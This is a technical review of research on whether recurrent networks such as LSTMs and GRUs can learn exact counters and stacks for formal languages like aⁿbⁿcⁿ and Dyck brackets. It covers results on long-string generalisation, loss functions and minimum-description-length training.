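If a GRU holds z at 0.9 and h̃ at 1 while it reads a's, its activation h goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.344, and each step is 10% smaller than the one before. After 50 a's, another a moves h by only 0.0005. To take equal steps of 0.01, the network would have to set 1 − z to 0.01 when h is 0, to 0.02 when h is 0.5, and to 0.1 when h is 0.9. It would need a different intermediate gate value for every count, and a saturated gate can't supply those because it stays near 0 or 1.

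A counter can work with shrinking steps if the b's reverse them. Rodriguez and Wiles's idealized counter does this by halving its distance to 1 for each a and doubling it for each b. A GRU can halve the distance with z = 0.5 and h̃ = 1, but doubling it the same way would require z = 2, and a gate cannot exceed 1. The GRU would have to count the b's with a second unit or hold z at 0 and r at 1, which would turn it into a simple recurrent network with all the difficulties of the oscillating solution.

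In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) tested whether the weighted average limits the GRU's ability to count by giving a GRU separate input and forget gates. It did about as well as an ordinary GRU of the same size, so removing the bound was not enough. They suspected that the remaining differences between the GRU and the LSTM, such as the GRU's lack of an output gate, were responsible. One plausible reason is that the modified GRU feeds its growing count into its own gates without a tanh to limit its size, so the amount added at each step changes as the count rises.

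A simple recurrent network can hold unbounded values if it replaces its squashing function with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. One unit can then add 1 for each a, another can add 1 for each b, and the output compares the two counts. Weiss and colleagues consider these networks equal to the LSTM in their ability to count, but note that they are notoriously hard to train because the error signal can grow out of control.

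Ten bounded units, each either on or off, could represent every number up to 1,023 in binary. But Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can't make a binary counter with three or more digits go up on one symbol and down on another. With three digits, counting up from 1 (001) gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must push the middle unit higher than the "down" symbol does. Counting up from 3 (011) gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so the "up" symbol must push the middle unit lower. But the network adds the symbol's contribution to that of the previous state, so the difference between the two symbols' contributions is the same in every state and can't be positive in one and negative in another.

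### Two cells for aⁿbⁿcⁿ

Gers and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, described LSTMs as the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Earlier networks, including the sequential cascaded network with multiplicative connections described above, had handled this language only for a short range of n. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, compared that network with the LSTM and also tried a new training method. All the networks in the comparison had about 70 weights and trained on strings with n from 1 to 10.

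| Network and training method | Runs that learned the training set | Longest n, average | Longest n, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential cascaded, gradient descent | 8% | 12 | 18 |
| LSTM, gradient descent | 90% | 28 | 52 |
| LSTM, Kalman filter | 100% | 434 | 2,743 |

The LSTM had only two memory cells. At every step, it had to predict every symbol that could legally come next, the same strict test that Suzgun and colleagues later used. The difficult parts were predicting the first c after the last b and the end marker after the last c.

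Gradient descent bases each change to the weights on the current error alone. A Kalman filter, which engineers use to estimate hidden quantities from noisy measurements, treats the weights as the hidden quantities and updates them using everything the network has seen so far. Training with the filter took 2,000 strings, compared with 45,000 for gradient descent, but each string took about 23 times as much computing, so the total computation was about the same. In one run with a different initial setting, the LSTM got every string right up to the tested limit of n = 10,000. In their slides for the paper, Gers and colleagues report a run that reached n = 22,463,683.

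These LSTMs had the same design and the same ten training strings, and all of them learned those strings perfectly, yet the best generalised thousands of times further than the average. Ten short strings are evidently not enough to determine exactly how a counter behaves.

Training on longer strings helped, and with n from 1 to 40, gradient descent produced an LSTM that was correct up to n = 500, the longest that Gers and colleagues tested for that method. This was probably the best run rather than a typical one, because Schmidhuber, Wierstra and colleagues, in *Training Recurrent Networks by Evolino*, reprint the 2001 averages as 28, 66, 91 and 120 for training up to n = 10, 20, 30 and 40. In a small modern rerun, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, five LSTMs with three cells, trained up to n = 10, reached between 18 and 29, which fits the first of these averages.

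Gers and colleagues generally found that each memory cell in the trained networks acted as a counter. The first cell's value rises with each a and falls with each b, signaling when the c's should begin. When the c's arrive, the cell's gates block new input and clear its value. The second cell does the same for the b's and c's and signals the end of the string. The slides contrast these steady counters with the oscillations in earlier networks.

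The cells took slightly larger steps down than up, which helps to signal the end of the b's. Suppose a cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the network predicts a c once the cell's value falls below zero. After n a's and n b's the cell holds exactly 0, so the network doesn't predict the c. If the cell subtracts 1.02 for each b instead, it holds −0.02n after n b's, which is below zero for every n. One b earlier it holds 1.02 − 0.02n, which is above zero as long as n is no more than 50. The larger step down therefore makes the value turn negative at the right time, but only up to a certain length.

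A counter with unequal steps can also fail on short strings. When Gers and colleagues trained LSTMs by gradient descent on only n = 20 and n = 21, 20% of the runs learned both strings, and the successful networks handled n from 17 to 23 on average. They could not handle aabbcc. A cell that adds 1, subtracts 1.1 and signals when its value falls below −1.5 behaves much like this. It is correct from n = 16 to n = 26, because its value never falls below −1.5 on shorter strings and does so too early on longer ones. Including the shortest strings in training rules out a threshold so far from zero.

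The narrow range came from the training method, not the LSTM itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues' method, Evolino, finds the memory cells' weights by random variation and selection, and calculates the output weights directly. Their best version, trained only on n = 40 and n = 41, was correct from n = 1 to n = 726 on average, compared with n = 35 to n = 45 for gradient descent. They plotted the values in one network's four cells on a string with n = 800, and in some of the cells the values rose and fell in straight lines as the cells counted the a's and b's.

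### LSTM and GRU on the same strings

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to accept or reject whole strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for aⁿbⁿ and n = 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Training continued until both types of network made no errors on a held-out set of similar strings.

The LSTM recognized aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256, then began to accept strings with one extra b instead of the correct ones. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b from n = 39 on, well inside its training range, and stopped accepting the correct strings after n = 198. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the LSTM was correct up to n = 100. The GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and rejected correct strings after n = 63.

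The GRU may have passed the held-out test despite such errors because of how Weiss and colleagues made the incorrect strings. They drew the number of a's and the number of b's independently, and two different numbers drawn from 1 to 100 differ by one only about 2% of the time. They therefore also built test sets of 1,000 strings in which the numbers differed by a few symbols at most. The LSTM classified 100% of these correctly for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU.

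Plots of every unit in each network, recorded as it read a thousand a's and then a thousand b's, made the LSTM's counting cell easy to identify. Its value rose during the a's and fell during the b's. The LSTM had learned the right method but carried it out with small errors, so it rejected this string. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, two of its cells clearly acted as counters. Some of the GRU's units may have counted within a limited range, but none did so clearly, and their values became erratic after about 1,750 symbols.

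Fun and colleagues saw the difference more clearly by using networks with only two units, whose state they could plot as a point on a plane. They trained these on aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to 10. In the best LSTM, each a moved the point down by about 0.4. The first b moved it sideways and up one step, and each later b moved it up another step until it was back near its starting height and the network predicted the end. The GRU's point also moved sideways at the first b, but its steps got smaller with every a, as expected from the weighted average.

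Two of their 20 LSTMs with peephole connections passed n = 100,000, where testing stopped. The best GRU reached n = 40. Typical results were much closer, with the LSTMs with peepholes averaging 18 without those two outliers and GRUs with a third unit averaging 10.6. Fun and colleagues recorded the longest n that each network reached at any time in training, which favours networks that count well only briefly.

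LSTM cells sometimes count when the task doesn't explicitly require it. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018), an LSTM with 100 hidden units learned to recall the middle item of sequences of 300 items. The contents of its cells predicted the current position in the sequence almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), and two individual units behaved like counters until the middle item arrived. Every sequence had the same length, so the network could identify the item to remember by counting.

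### Counts that change direction many times

In aⁿbⁿ the count changes direction only once, so a network can use one procedure for the a's and another for the b's, as the oscillating networks did with their two fixed points. It never has to increase the count again after starting to reduce it. In Dyck-1 the count can change direction at any symbol, and in the string "()()()…" with 25 pairs it does so 49 times. Suzgun and colleagues call this dynamic counting and tested whether recurrent networks could learn it.

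They trained each design ten times on 10,000 balanced strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and tested it on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. They did the same for shuffles of two and of six Dyck-1 languages, with 30,000 training strings for the shuffle of six. The networks were small, with three hidden units for Dyck-1, four for the shuffle of two and eight for the shuffle of six. An opening bracket is always legal in these languages, so the network only has to predict which types of closing bracket are legal at each step. A closing bracket is legal only when the count for its type is above zero, so the network has to test every counter for zero after every symbol.

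The table gives the median percentage of long strings on which every prediction was correct, with the range over the ten runs in brackets.

| Language | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.2 (0.1–24.4) | 84.4 (67.7–95.6) | 100 (99.98–100) |
| Shuffle of two | 2.8 (0.5–25.6) | 93.1 (83.7–95.2) | 99.4 (96.8–99.98) |
| Shuffle of six | 0.2 (0–0.6) | 85.1 (52.0–97.3) | 98.1 (82.9–99.7) |

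The simple recurrent networks failed to learn even the training strings, with a median score of 47% on those for Dyck-1. Bodén and Blair also failed to train small networks on balanced brackets from random weights. The GRUs learned the training strings almost perfectly and lost accuracy only on the longer ones. The drop in accuracy looks large partly because one wrong prediction fails the whole string. If errors at different steps were independent, a score of 84.4% on strings of 75 symbols would mean that about 99.8% of individual predictions were correct.

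Suzgun and colleagues also reduced the LSTM to a single hidden unit, and it still learned Dyck-1. The value of its one cell rose at each opening bracket and fell at each closing one. Two units were enough for the shuffle of two. In an LSTM trained on the shuffle of six, six of the eight cells each followed the depth of one bracket type. In some cases, spare units counted the length of the string instead. Together with the scores, this is good evidence that the LSTM can add and subtract in any order and run several counters side by side. None of the designs learned Dyck-2, which needs a stack.

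Suzgun and colleagues describe their Dyck-1 result as unbounded dynamic counting, but strings of 100 symbols are too short to establish that. They contain at most 50 pairs of brackets, too few to reveal a small difference between how much the counter rises at an opening bracket and how much it falls at a closing one.

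## Why trained counters fail on long strings

Suzgun and colleagues tested their one-unit LSTM on strings of at most 100 symbols. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the experiment and added a test on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. They used the same kind of training data, 10,000 balanced strings of 2 to 50 symbols. They compared ten LSTMs, ten GRUs and ten ReLU networks, each with a single hidden unit. They chose the ten best ReLU networks from 30, because many never learned the task.

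| Network | Correct on 52–100 symbols (average) | Correct on 1,000 symbols | First error on 1,000 symbols (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | none | symbol 917 |
| ReLU | 74% | 4% in one network, none in the rest | symbol 872 |
| GRU | 93% | none | symbol 473 |

The position of the first error overstates the LSTMs' accuracy. A random balanced string of this length rarely returns to depth zero before its end, so a counter can drift for hundreds of symbols before causing a wrong prediction.

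### Two conditions for exact counting

A single linear unit, with no gates and no squashing function, is the simplest network that can count. It starts at 0 and follows the rule

hₜ = Uhₜ₋₁ + a for an opening bracket

hₜ = Uhₜ₋₁ + b for a closing bracket

The string counts as balanced if h ends at zero. This unit can't check the order of the brackets, because that would require treating negative values differently from positive ones. Its task is therefore easier than Dyck-1, since it accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves that the unit classifies every string correctly if and only if U = 1 and b = −a.

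If both conditions hold, h is always a times the number of unmatched opening brackets, so the unit is exact. Their proof of the converse uses strings of up to four symbols, but strings of two are enough. The string "()" must end at zero, which gives b = −Ua. The string ")(" must also end at zero, which gives a = −Ub = U²a. Since a can't be zero, U is 1 or −1. If U were −1, the string "((" would also end at zero, so U must be 1 and b must be −a.

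In practice, training only requires h to fall on the correct side of a threshold, and on short strings many different sets of weights achieve that. If h had to be exactly zero, very short strings would be enough to determine the weights.

Suppose a = 1, b = −1 and U = 0.999. After n opening brackets, h is (1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U), slightly less than n. After n closing brackets as well, it is

−(1 − Uⁿ)²/(1 − U)

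This residue is −0.1 at n = 10 and −2.4 at n = 50. If the network treats anything below 0.5 as zero, it works as long as h stays above 0.5 until the last closing bracket. One bracket before the end, h should be 1, but it is about 1 plus the residue. That is 0.53 at n = 22 but 0.48 at n = 23, so at n = 23 the network marks the end of the string one bracket too early. This error would not appear in training on strings up to n = 20.

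For small n the residue is roughly −(1 − U)n², so doubling the depth quadruples the error. Depth matters far more than length. 25 nested pairs leave a residue of −0.61, while 25 pairs in a row, "()()()…", leave only −0.02. When the two steps are mismatched instead, as in the imaginary network that added 1 and subtracted 0.99, every pair adds the same error, however the brackets are ordered.

The two errors can also cancel at one depth. With U = 0.999 and b = −0.99, the residue at n = 10 is almost zero, but at n = 50 it is −1.9. A network can therefore fit its training lengths very closely even when both weights are wrong.

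In an LSTM, the forget gate corresponds to U. El-Naggar and colleagues gave their networks 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, like the leaking counter in the example. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, and most ReLU networks failed at the last symbol because their count was still above zero. On strings of equal length, the LSTMs and GRUs did better when the nesting was shallower, which is also consistent with a leak. A cursory inspection found saturated gates in only a few networks.

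Longer training helped little. LSTMs with a lower loss on held-out strings tended to fail later (R² = 0.51), but the loss fell more and more slowly as training continued. No LSTM in the study got a 1,000-symbol string right.

### Training can move away from the exact weights

The 2023 study of the linear unit also included training experiments on strings of only 2, 4 or 8 symbols, with ten runs for each setting. One task was to decide whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. The other was to decide whether it had more, fewer or the same number. The table gives average accuracy on longer strings for units without a bias term.

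| Training length | Two classes, 20 symbols | Two classes, 50 symbols | Three classes, 20 symbols | Three classes, 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

Accuracy on the training strings was 100% in every setting except the three-class task with strings of length 2, where it averaged 90%. The trained weights did not meet the two conditions, though they came closer as the training strings got longer. In the three-class task, some units trained on strings of 8 symbols scored 100% on strings of 50, so inexact weights can still give a perfect score at six times the training length.

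El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, asked whether the loss favours the exact weights. They used a single ReLU unit, which needs a third condition, that a is positive. It ignores a closing bracket at depth zero, because ReLU turns the resulting −1 back into 0. With exact weights, it made no errors on their balanced strings, including those with 1,000 and 2,000 symbols.

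They then varied U between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and a between 0.98 and 1.02, and computed the loss at each setting. The unit counted furthest at the exact weights, but both loss functions they tried, mean squared error and the −log p loss, were lowest at other settings.

A likely reason is that the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose the network's output for "a closing bracket is legal" is σ(h − 0.5). An exact counter then outputs 0.38 at depth 0 and 0.62 at depth 1. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, but they are far enough from 0 and 1 to add to the loss. Only about 5% of the positions in the training strings were at depth 0. Weights that push the count slightly too high make the output more confident at the other 95%, and add only a little to the loss at depth 0. In the trained networks, U and the ratio of the two steps did tend to be too large. A steeper output function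 would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't single out the exact counter, because any counter that gets all the training strings right can push its loss towards zero in the same way.

El-Naggar and colleagues started networks with the exact weights for counting and then trained them. After training with mean squared error, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 76% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, and to 1.2% on strings of 1,000 symbols. With the −log p loss, accuracy fell to 95.5% and 2.9%. Finding the exact solution is therefore only part of the difficulty, because gradient descent also moves away from it.

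The same study also found that networks that are accurate on long, shallow strings can still fail on deeper strings of the same length. Some networks were trained on strings with many surplus closing brackets, which kept the average depth below 1. Of 25 such networks that started from random weights and were trained with mean squared error, five learned the task. All five were correct on every 1,000-symbol string of this kind, but they were correct on only 3.2% of balanced 1,000-symbol strings, where the average depth was 27. Surplus closing brackets also help a ReLU unit by repeatedly resetting it to exactly zero, which erases any drift.

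One remedy is to build a counter into the network. In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) designed a module that holds a whole number and can't drift, and gave it artificial gradients so that the surrounding network could still learn by gradient descent. Networks with the module did better than standard ones, but this doesn't show whether training alone can produce an exact counter.

### When the incorrect strings are too easy

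In accept/reject classification, a network that counts poorly can also go undetected if the incorrect strings are random. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) measured this by training LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500, with three kinds of incorrect string. The easiest were random, the next were correct strings with up to a quarter of their symbols edited, and the hardest broke the rule only slightly, for example with one a too few and one b too many.

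On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the fully trained LSTMs' average accuracy over ten runs fell from 99.3% on random incorrect strings to 90.2% and then 74.4% on harder ones. The study also tested LSTMs that kept their random initial recurrent weights and trained only the final classifier. These scored 93.1%, 78.6% and 74.5%. On the hardest strings, training the whole network did not improve average accuracy, though the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5%. A score of 93% on random incorrect strings is therefore not evidence of counting, since a network that has learned nothing about counting can reach it.

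The study attributes part of the problem to the LSTM's output, because the classifier receives only the tanh of the cell's contents. If the cell adds 0.98 for each a and subtracts 0.95 for each b, it holds 3 after 100 of each, when it should hold 0. After 200 of each it holds 6, and one extra b changes the tanh by only 0.00007, so the classifier can't distinguish a correct string from one with a surplus b. Plots of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1 showed a more abrupt failure, in which the cell counted a run of opening brackets steadily but lost the count when a closing bracket arrived.

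Second-order networks, in which the input multiplies the previous state, averaged 82.1% on the hardest strings, although the study concludes that they lack a mechanism for counting. Their results varied much less between runs, so their higher average reflects stability rather than a better algorithm.

### Charging for the size of the network

If the usual loss doesn't favour exact counting, a different objective might. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the principle of minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine sending the training strings to someone as a file, by first sending a network and then using its predictions to compress the strings. MDL prefers the network that makes the whole file shortest:

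total length = |G| + |D:G|

Here |D:G| is the length of the compressed strings, the sum of −log₂ p over all symbols, much like the usual loss. |G| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, including its units, connections, activation functions and weights.

Each weight is a fraction, encoded as a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator, and larger whole numbers take more bits. A weight of 1 takes about 7 bits, while 0.999, or 999/1000, takes about 43. MDL therefore selects 0.999 over 1 only if it saves more than 36 bits on the training strings. By contrast, the standard penalties, L1 and L2, are both slightly smaller for 0.999 than for 1, because L1 adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss and L2 adds its square.

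The description length jumps when a weight changes from one fraction to another, so it has no useful gradient. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm with 125,000 networks, divided into 250 groups that occasionally exchanged members. At each step, the algorithm drew two networks from a group and replaced the worse-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other. An alteration could add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight or an activation function. The algorithm ran for 25,000 generations.

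From 500 training strings with n at most 22, the search found networks that were fully accurate on the predictable steps of aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ. For the first three, the test covered about a thousand further values of n. The search also solved binary addition and learned which symbols are legal in Dyck-1. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations. The best scored 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ, which is the score a network gets if it predicts every predictable symbol correctly except the end marker.

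Lan and colleagues chose the MDL networks they reported as the best of three runs by test score. When they chose by training score instead, the result for aⁿbⁿcⁿ dropped to 97.6%.

The network for aⁿbⁿ has one hidden unit, which receives +2 for each a and −1 at every step, so its value rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. The network turns the scores from three output units into probabilities by setting negative scores to zero and dividing by the total. The score for the end marker is always about 0.0000003.

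| Situation | Score for a | Score for b | Resulting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of string | 7/3 | 0 | a |
| After an a | 7/3 | 1 | a with probability 0.7, b with 0.3 |
| After a b, counter above 0 | 0 | 1 | b |
| After a b, counter at 0 | 0 | 0 | end marker |

In the last row, the end marker has the highest score because every other score is exactly zero. These four cases cover every position in every string of the language, and none of them depends on n. This proves that the probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for every n the counter can hold.

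The proof for Dyck-1 shows only that the network gives zero probability to a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and to the end marker when one is still open. The true probability of another opening bracket is always 0.3, but the network's estimate falls from 0.33 at depth 1 to 0.11 at depth 10. Deep strings were rare in training, so a more accurate rule would have saved few bits in encoding the training data.

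### Why the usual penalties miss the exact solution

The standard networks in that comparison differed from the MDL networks in their building blocks and training method as well as their objective. Lan and colleagues therefore ran the same genetic search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives.

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
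| Errors plus L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Errors plus L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Errors plus description length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The best possible test loss was 0.258. The loss is infinite if the network gives zero probability to a symbol that then occurs. The other three objectives all produced networks that fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, by learning chance patterns in the sample.

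*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) made the same comparison for the LSTM, using the hand-built network that accepts aⁿbⁿ exactly. The trained networks came from 3,360 configurations, which varied the penalty, the amount of data and the starting weights. Some also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, or early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving. The best trained network was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

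On the training strings, the two networks had the same average loss, 0.358. A third network, trained without early stopping or a penalty, reached 0.357, slightly better than the exact solution, but did worse on long strings. A failure at n = 73 barely affects the loss because the strings were sampled with a probability of 0.7 for each additional a, so even n = 50 would appear only about eight times in a billion strings.

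L1 and L2 regularization make the problem worse for an LSTM because they penalize large weights heavily, and the hand-built exact network uses weights of 127 and more to saturate its gates. With the weakest L2 penalty, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the trained one. Dropout and early stopping don't change which network has the lowest loss. Early stopping can halt training before the network overfits, and the best trained network used it, but it doesn't guide training towards an exact counter.

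The order reversed under MDL, where the exact network scored 3,920 and the trained one 5,880. The exact network also had the best score among the nearby networks tested. This result is weaker than it looks, because the study explored only two random directions around the network, and almost any random change turns a weight of 0 or 127 into a long fraction, which MDL penalizes.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests this more strongly by starting the genetic search from perfect networks. On Dyck-1, the network selected by MDL had a test loss within 0.1% of the optimum. The loss ended 7.5% above the optimum with L1, 10.7% with L2, and 15.1% with only a size limit. When the search could change only the weights, the gaps on the three counting languages shrank to 1.3% or less under every objective, so added units and connections had caused much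 of the increase in loss. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect weights, though only slightly without a penalty.

MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. On Dyck-2, when the search could change the design, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. The smaller network saved 252 bits and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the 500 training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would score better only with about 14,000 training strings or more. MDL therefore favours an exact rule when there is enough data to offset the rule's extra bits, and a good approximation otherwise.

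The method also requires a lot of computation. Each genetic search in the 2025 study used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. The study suggests looking for a smooth substitute for description length that gradient descent could use. It did not test transformers.

The other limit is the search for a good network. In the 2021 experiments, the genetic algorithm reached only 99.9% accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. It also failed to find a working stack for Dyck-2, even with twice as many networks and 20,000 training strings. The objective did not cause this failure, because Lan and colleagues had built a working stack by hand from the same components, and it had a better MDL score than anything the search found. They suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete. If so, a partial stack would not improve the score,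 so the search would not select for it, whereas a counter needs only a single unit that feeds back to itself.

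## Several types of bracket and the need for a stack

Lan and colleagues' genetic search found exact counters but no working stack. A stack must store much more than a counter because it records the order of the open brackets as well as their number.

With k types of bracket and a depth of m, there are kᵐ possible stacks, so a memory needs at least m·log₂k bits to distinguish them. For 20 open brackets of two types, that is 20 bits. Two counters that record only how many of each type are open need about 4.4 bits, because there are just 21 cases, from 0 round and 20 square to 20 round and 0 square. With two types, each further open bracket adds a bit to the stack, whereas a counter needs another bit only when the largest number it must hold doubles. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the m·log₂k bound applies to any rule for updating the memory. If each hidden unit stores p bits, the network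 needs at least (m·log₂k)/p units. To handle deeper nesting, a network must store more bits in each unit, have more units, or use a separate memory that can grow.

### A whole stack in one number

A single number s with enough digits can hold an entire stack of round and square brackets. The number starts at 0, which represents the empty stack, and changes as follows.

| Operation | New value of s |
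|---|---|
| Push ( | s/4 + 1/4 |
| Push [ | s/4 + 3/4 |
| Pop ( | 4s − 1 |
| Pop [ | 4s − 3 |

If the top bracket is round, s lies between 1/4 and 1/2. If it is square, s lies between 3/4 and 1. The string "([" takes s to 0.25 and then 0.8125, while "[(" takes it to 0.75 and then 0.4375, so s encodes the order of the brackets. After "([", a round closing bracket would be an error, because 0.8125 is in the range for a square bracket. A square closing bracket restores the earlier value, since 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25.

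Every push divides the older contents by 4, so two stacks of ten brackets that differ only at the bottom differ in s by about 0.000002. Popping reverses the division but also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten pops and makes the bottom bracket unreadable. Each extra decimal digit of precision allows fewer than two more brackets, compared with about seven more a's in the oscillating network that reached n = 16. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can count to about 16.8 million but holds this kind of stack exactly only up to 12 brackets.

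With unlimited precision, the method has no depth limit. Hewitt and colleagues report that Korsky and Berwick used a version that halves and doubles the number to prove that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can recognize any context-free language. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, point out that a tiny change in such a number can replace one stored symbol with another. Gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, so it works badly with this kind of memory. Even so, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, cite work in which some small recurrent networks learned similar encodings when trained on copying and palindrome tasks.

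### LSTMs with several types of bracket

A single LSTM cell can learn to count one type of bracket, and LSTMs also seem at first to handle several types well. In *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Skachkova, Trost and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 131,072 random strings with up to five types of bracket. They then removed the last bracket from each of 10,000 new strings and had the networks predict it. On strings with four types of bracket and an average length of about 8 symbols, the LSTM was right 99.98% of the time, the GRU 99.6% and the simple recurrent network 96.6%.

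However, this task doesn't need a stack. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that only one bracket is still open when the last one is missing. A network with one counter per type can close the type whose counter is above zero. In "[()()", the round counter is at 0 and the square counter is at 1, so the answer is "]". The results by length also look like those from counting tasks. The GRU became unreliable beyond about 20 symbols, while the LSTM stayed almost perfect up to the longest strings, at around 180.

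Skachkova and colleagues also measured predictions at every position, where order does matter, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely symbols a network is choosing between. With four types of bracket, the LSTM's perplexity was 3.40, close to the best possible value of 3.33. But the test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings and most were short, so a good average is weak evidence that the network can handle deep nesting.

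Sennhauser and Berwick tested depth separately. They generated a million strings of 100 symbols with two types of bracket and used half for training. The LSTM read the start of a string and predicted which type of closing bracket came next, so random guessing would be right half the time. With 50 hidden units, the LSTM had an error rate of 0.38%.

They then held out some depths during training. For each prediction of a closing bracket, they measured the greatest depth inside the clause, meaning everything between that bracket and its opening partner. They also measured the clause's length, which they called the distance.

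| Used in training | Result on held-out cases |
|---|---|
| Odd depths only | error 5.9 times as high, on average |
| Distances 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on | error 5.4 times as high, on average |
| A random half of the depths or distances | much worse, or no generalization |
| Depths below 13, or distances below 11 | much worse, or no generalization |

The figures are for networks with 10 hidden units, which generalized best. In networks with many more units, even the evenly spaced held-out cases had error rates 8 to 14 times as high as the training cases.

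To find out what the LSTM stored, Sennhauser and Berwick froze its weights and trained a second network to recover earlier symbols from its internal state. If the fourth-to-last symbol belonged to a bracket pair that had already closed, the second network got its type wrong 33% of the time. If the bracket was still open, the error was below 1.8%. The LSTM had learned to keep the open brackets and discard the closed ones, as a stack does. Depth was harder to recover. Even with 50 hidden units, the estimates were off by 1.34 on average, although a single-layer decoder might miss a depth stored in a more complicated form.

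They concluded that the LSTM had learned a "sequential statistical approximation" and not the rules of the language. They argued that a network that had learned the correct rules would generalize, and theirs generalized poorly. The failure at greater depths supports this only weakly, because a network could follow the right rules and still run out of memory. The failure at even depths is stronger evidence, because a network that handles depths 11 and 13 has enough memory for depth 12, and a stack treats all three the same way. But the information the LSTM kept and discarded suggests that it had learned part of the method and stored the open brackets unreliably.

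Jean-Philippe Bernardy published a similar study in 2018. Sennhauser and Berwick report that he built test strings by joining training strings together or nesting them inside more brackets. In their own study, they instead held out whole depths and distances, so that test strings would be less likely to contain familiar pieces. Suzgun and colleagues write that Bernardy compared LSTMs and GRUs with his own design, whose units have stack-like states, and that his design appeared to generalize well to deeper and longer strings.

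### Storing a shallow stack in an ordinary network

An LSTM can store a stack if the nesting depth is limited. Hewitt and colleagues show how to build one for Dyck-(k,m), which has k types of bracket and allows at most m brackets to be open at once. The memory cells are divided into m slots that each hold one open bracket, with the oldest in slot 1.

To push a bracket, the network sends the bracket's code to every slot, but the input gates open only at the first empty one. To pop, the forget gates clear the highest occupied slot. The output gates pass on only the contents of the highest occupied slot, and the other gates use that output to locate the top of the stack at the next step. For the string "([])", the network stores the round bracket in slot 1 and the square one in slot 2, then clears slot 2 when it reads "]" and slot 1 when it reads ")".

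A simple recurrent network has no gates and multiplies its previous state by the same weights for every symbol, so it can't shift the stack one way for an opening bracket and the other way for a closing one. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by having the network compute both results at every step, in two separate groups of units. The input symbol adds a large negative number to the wrong group, which sets it to zero. This takes twice as many units as the LSTM version.

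The code for each bracket also has to be short. Eight types need three binary digits, but an output unit that only adds up its inputs would detect the two 1s of 011 in 111 as well. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each number followed by a copy with every digit flipped, so 011 becomes 011100 and 111 becomes 111000. Each code then has three 1s and shares at most two of them with any other code.

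With a few extra units for each slot, the LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂k⌉ − m hidden units (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), which is within a constant factor of the lower bound. For k = 100,000 types, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of m = 3, the formula gives 150 units. A general method that assigns every possible stack its own unit would need about 10²⁰.

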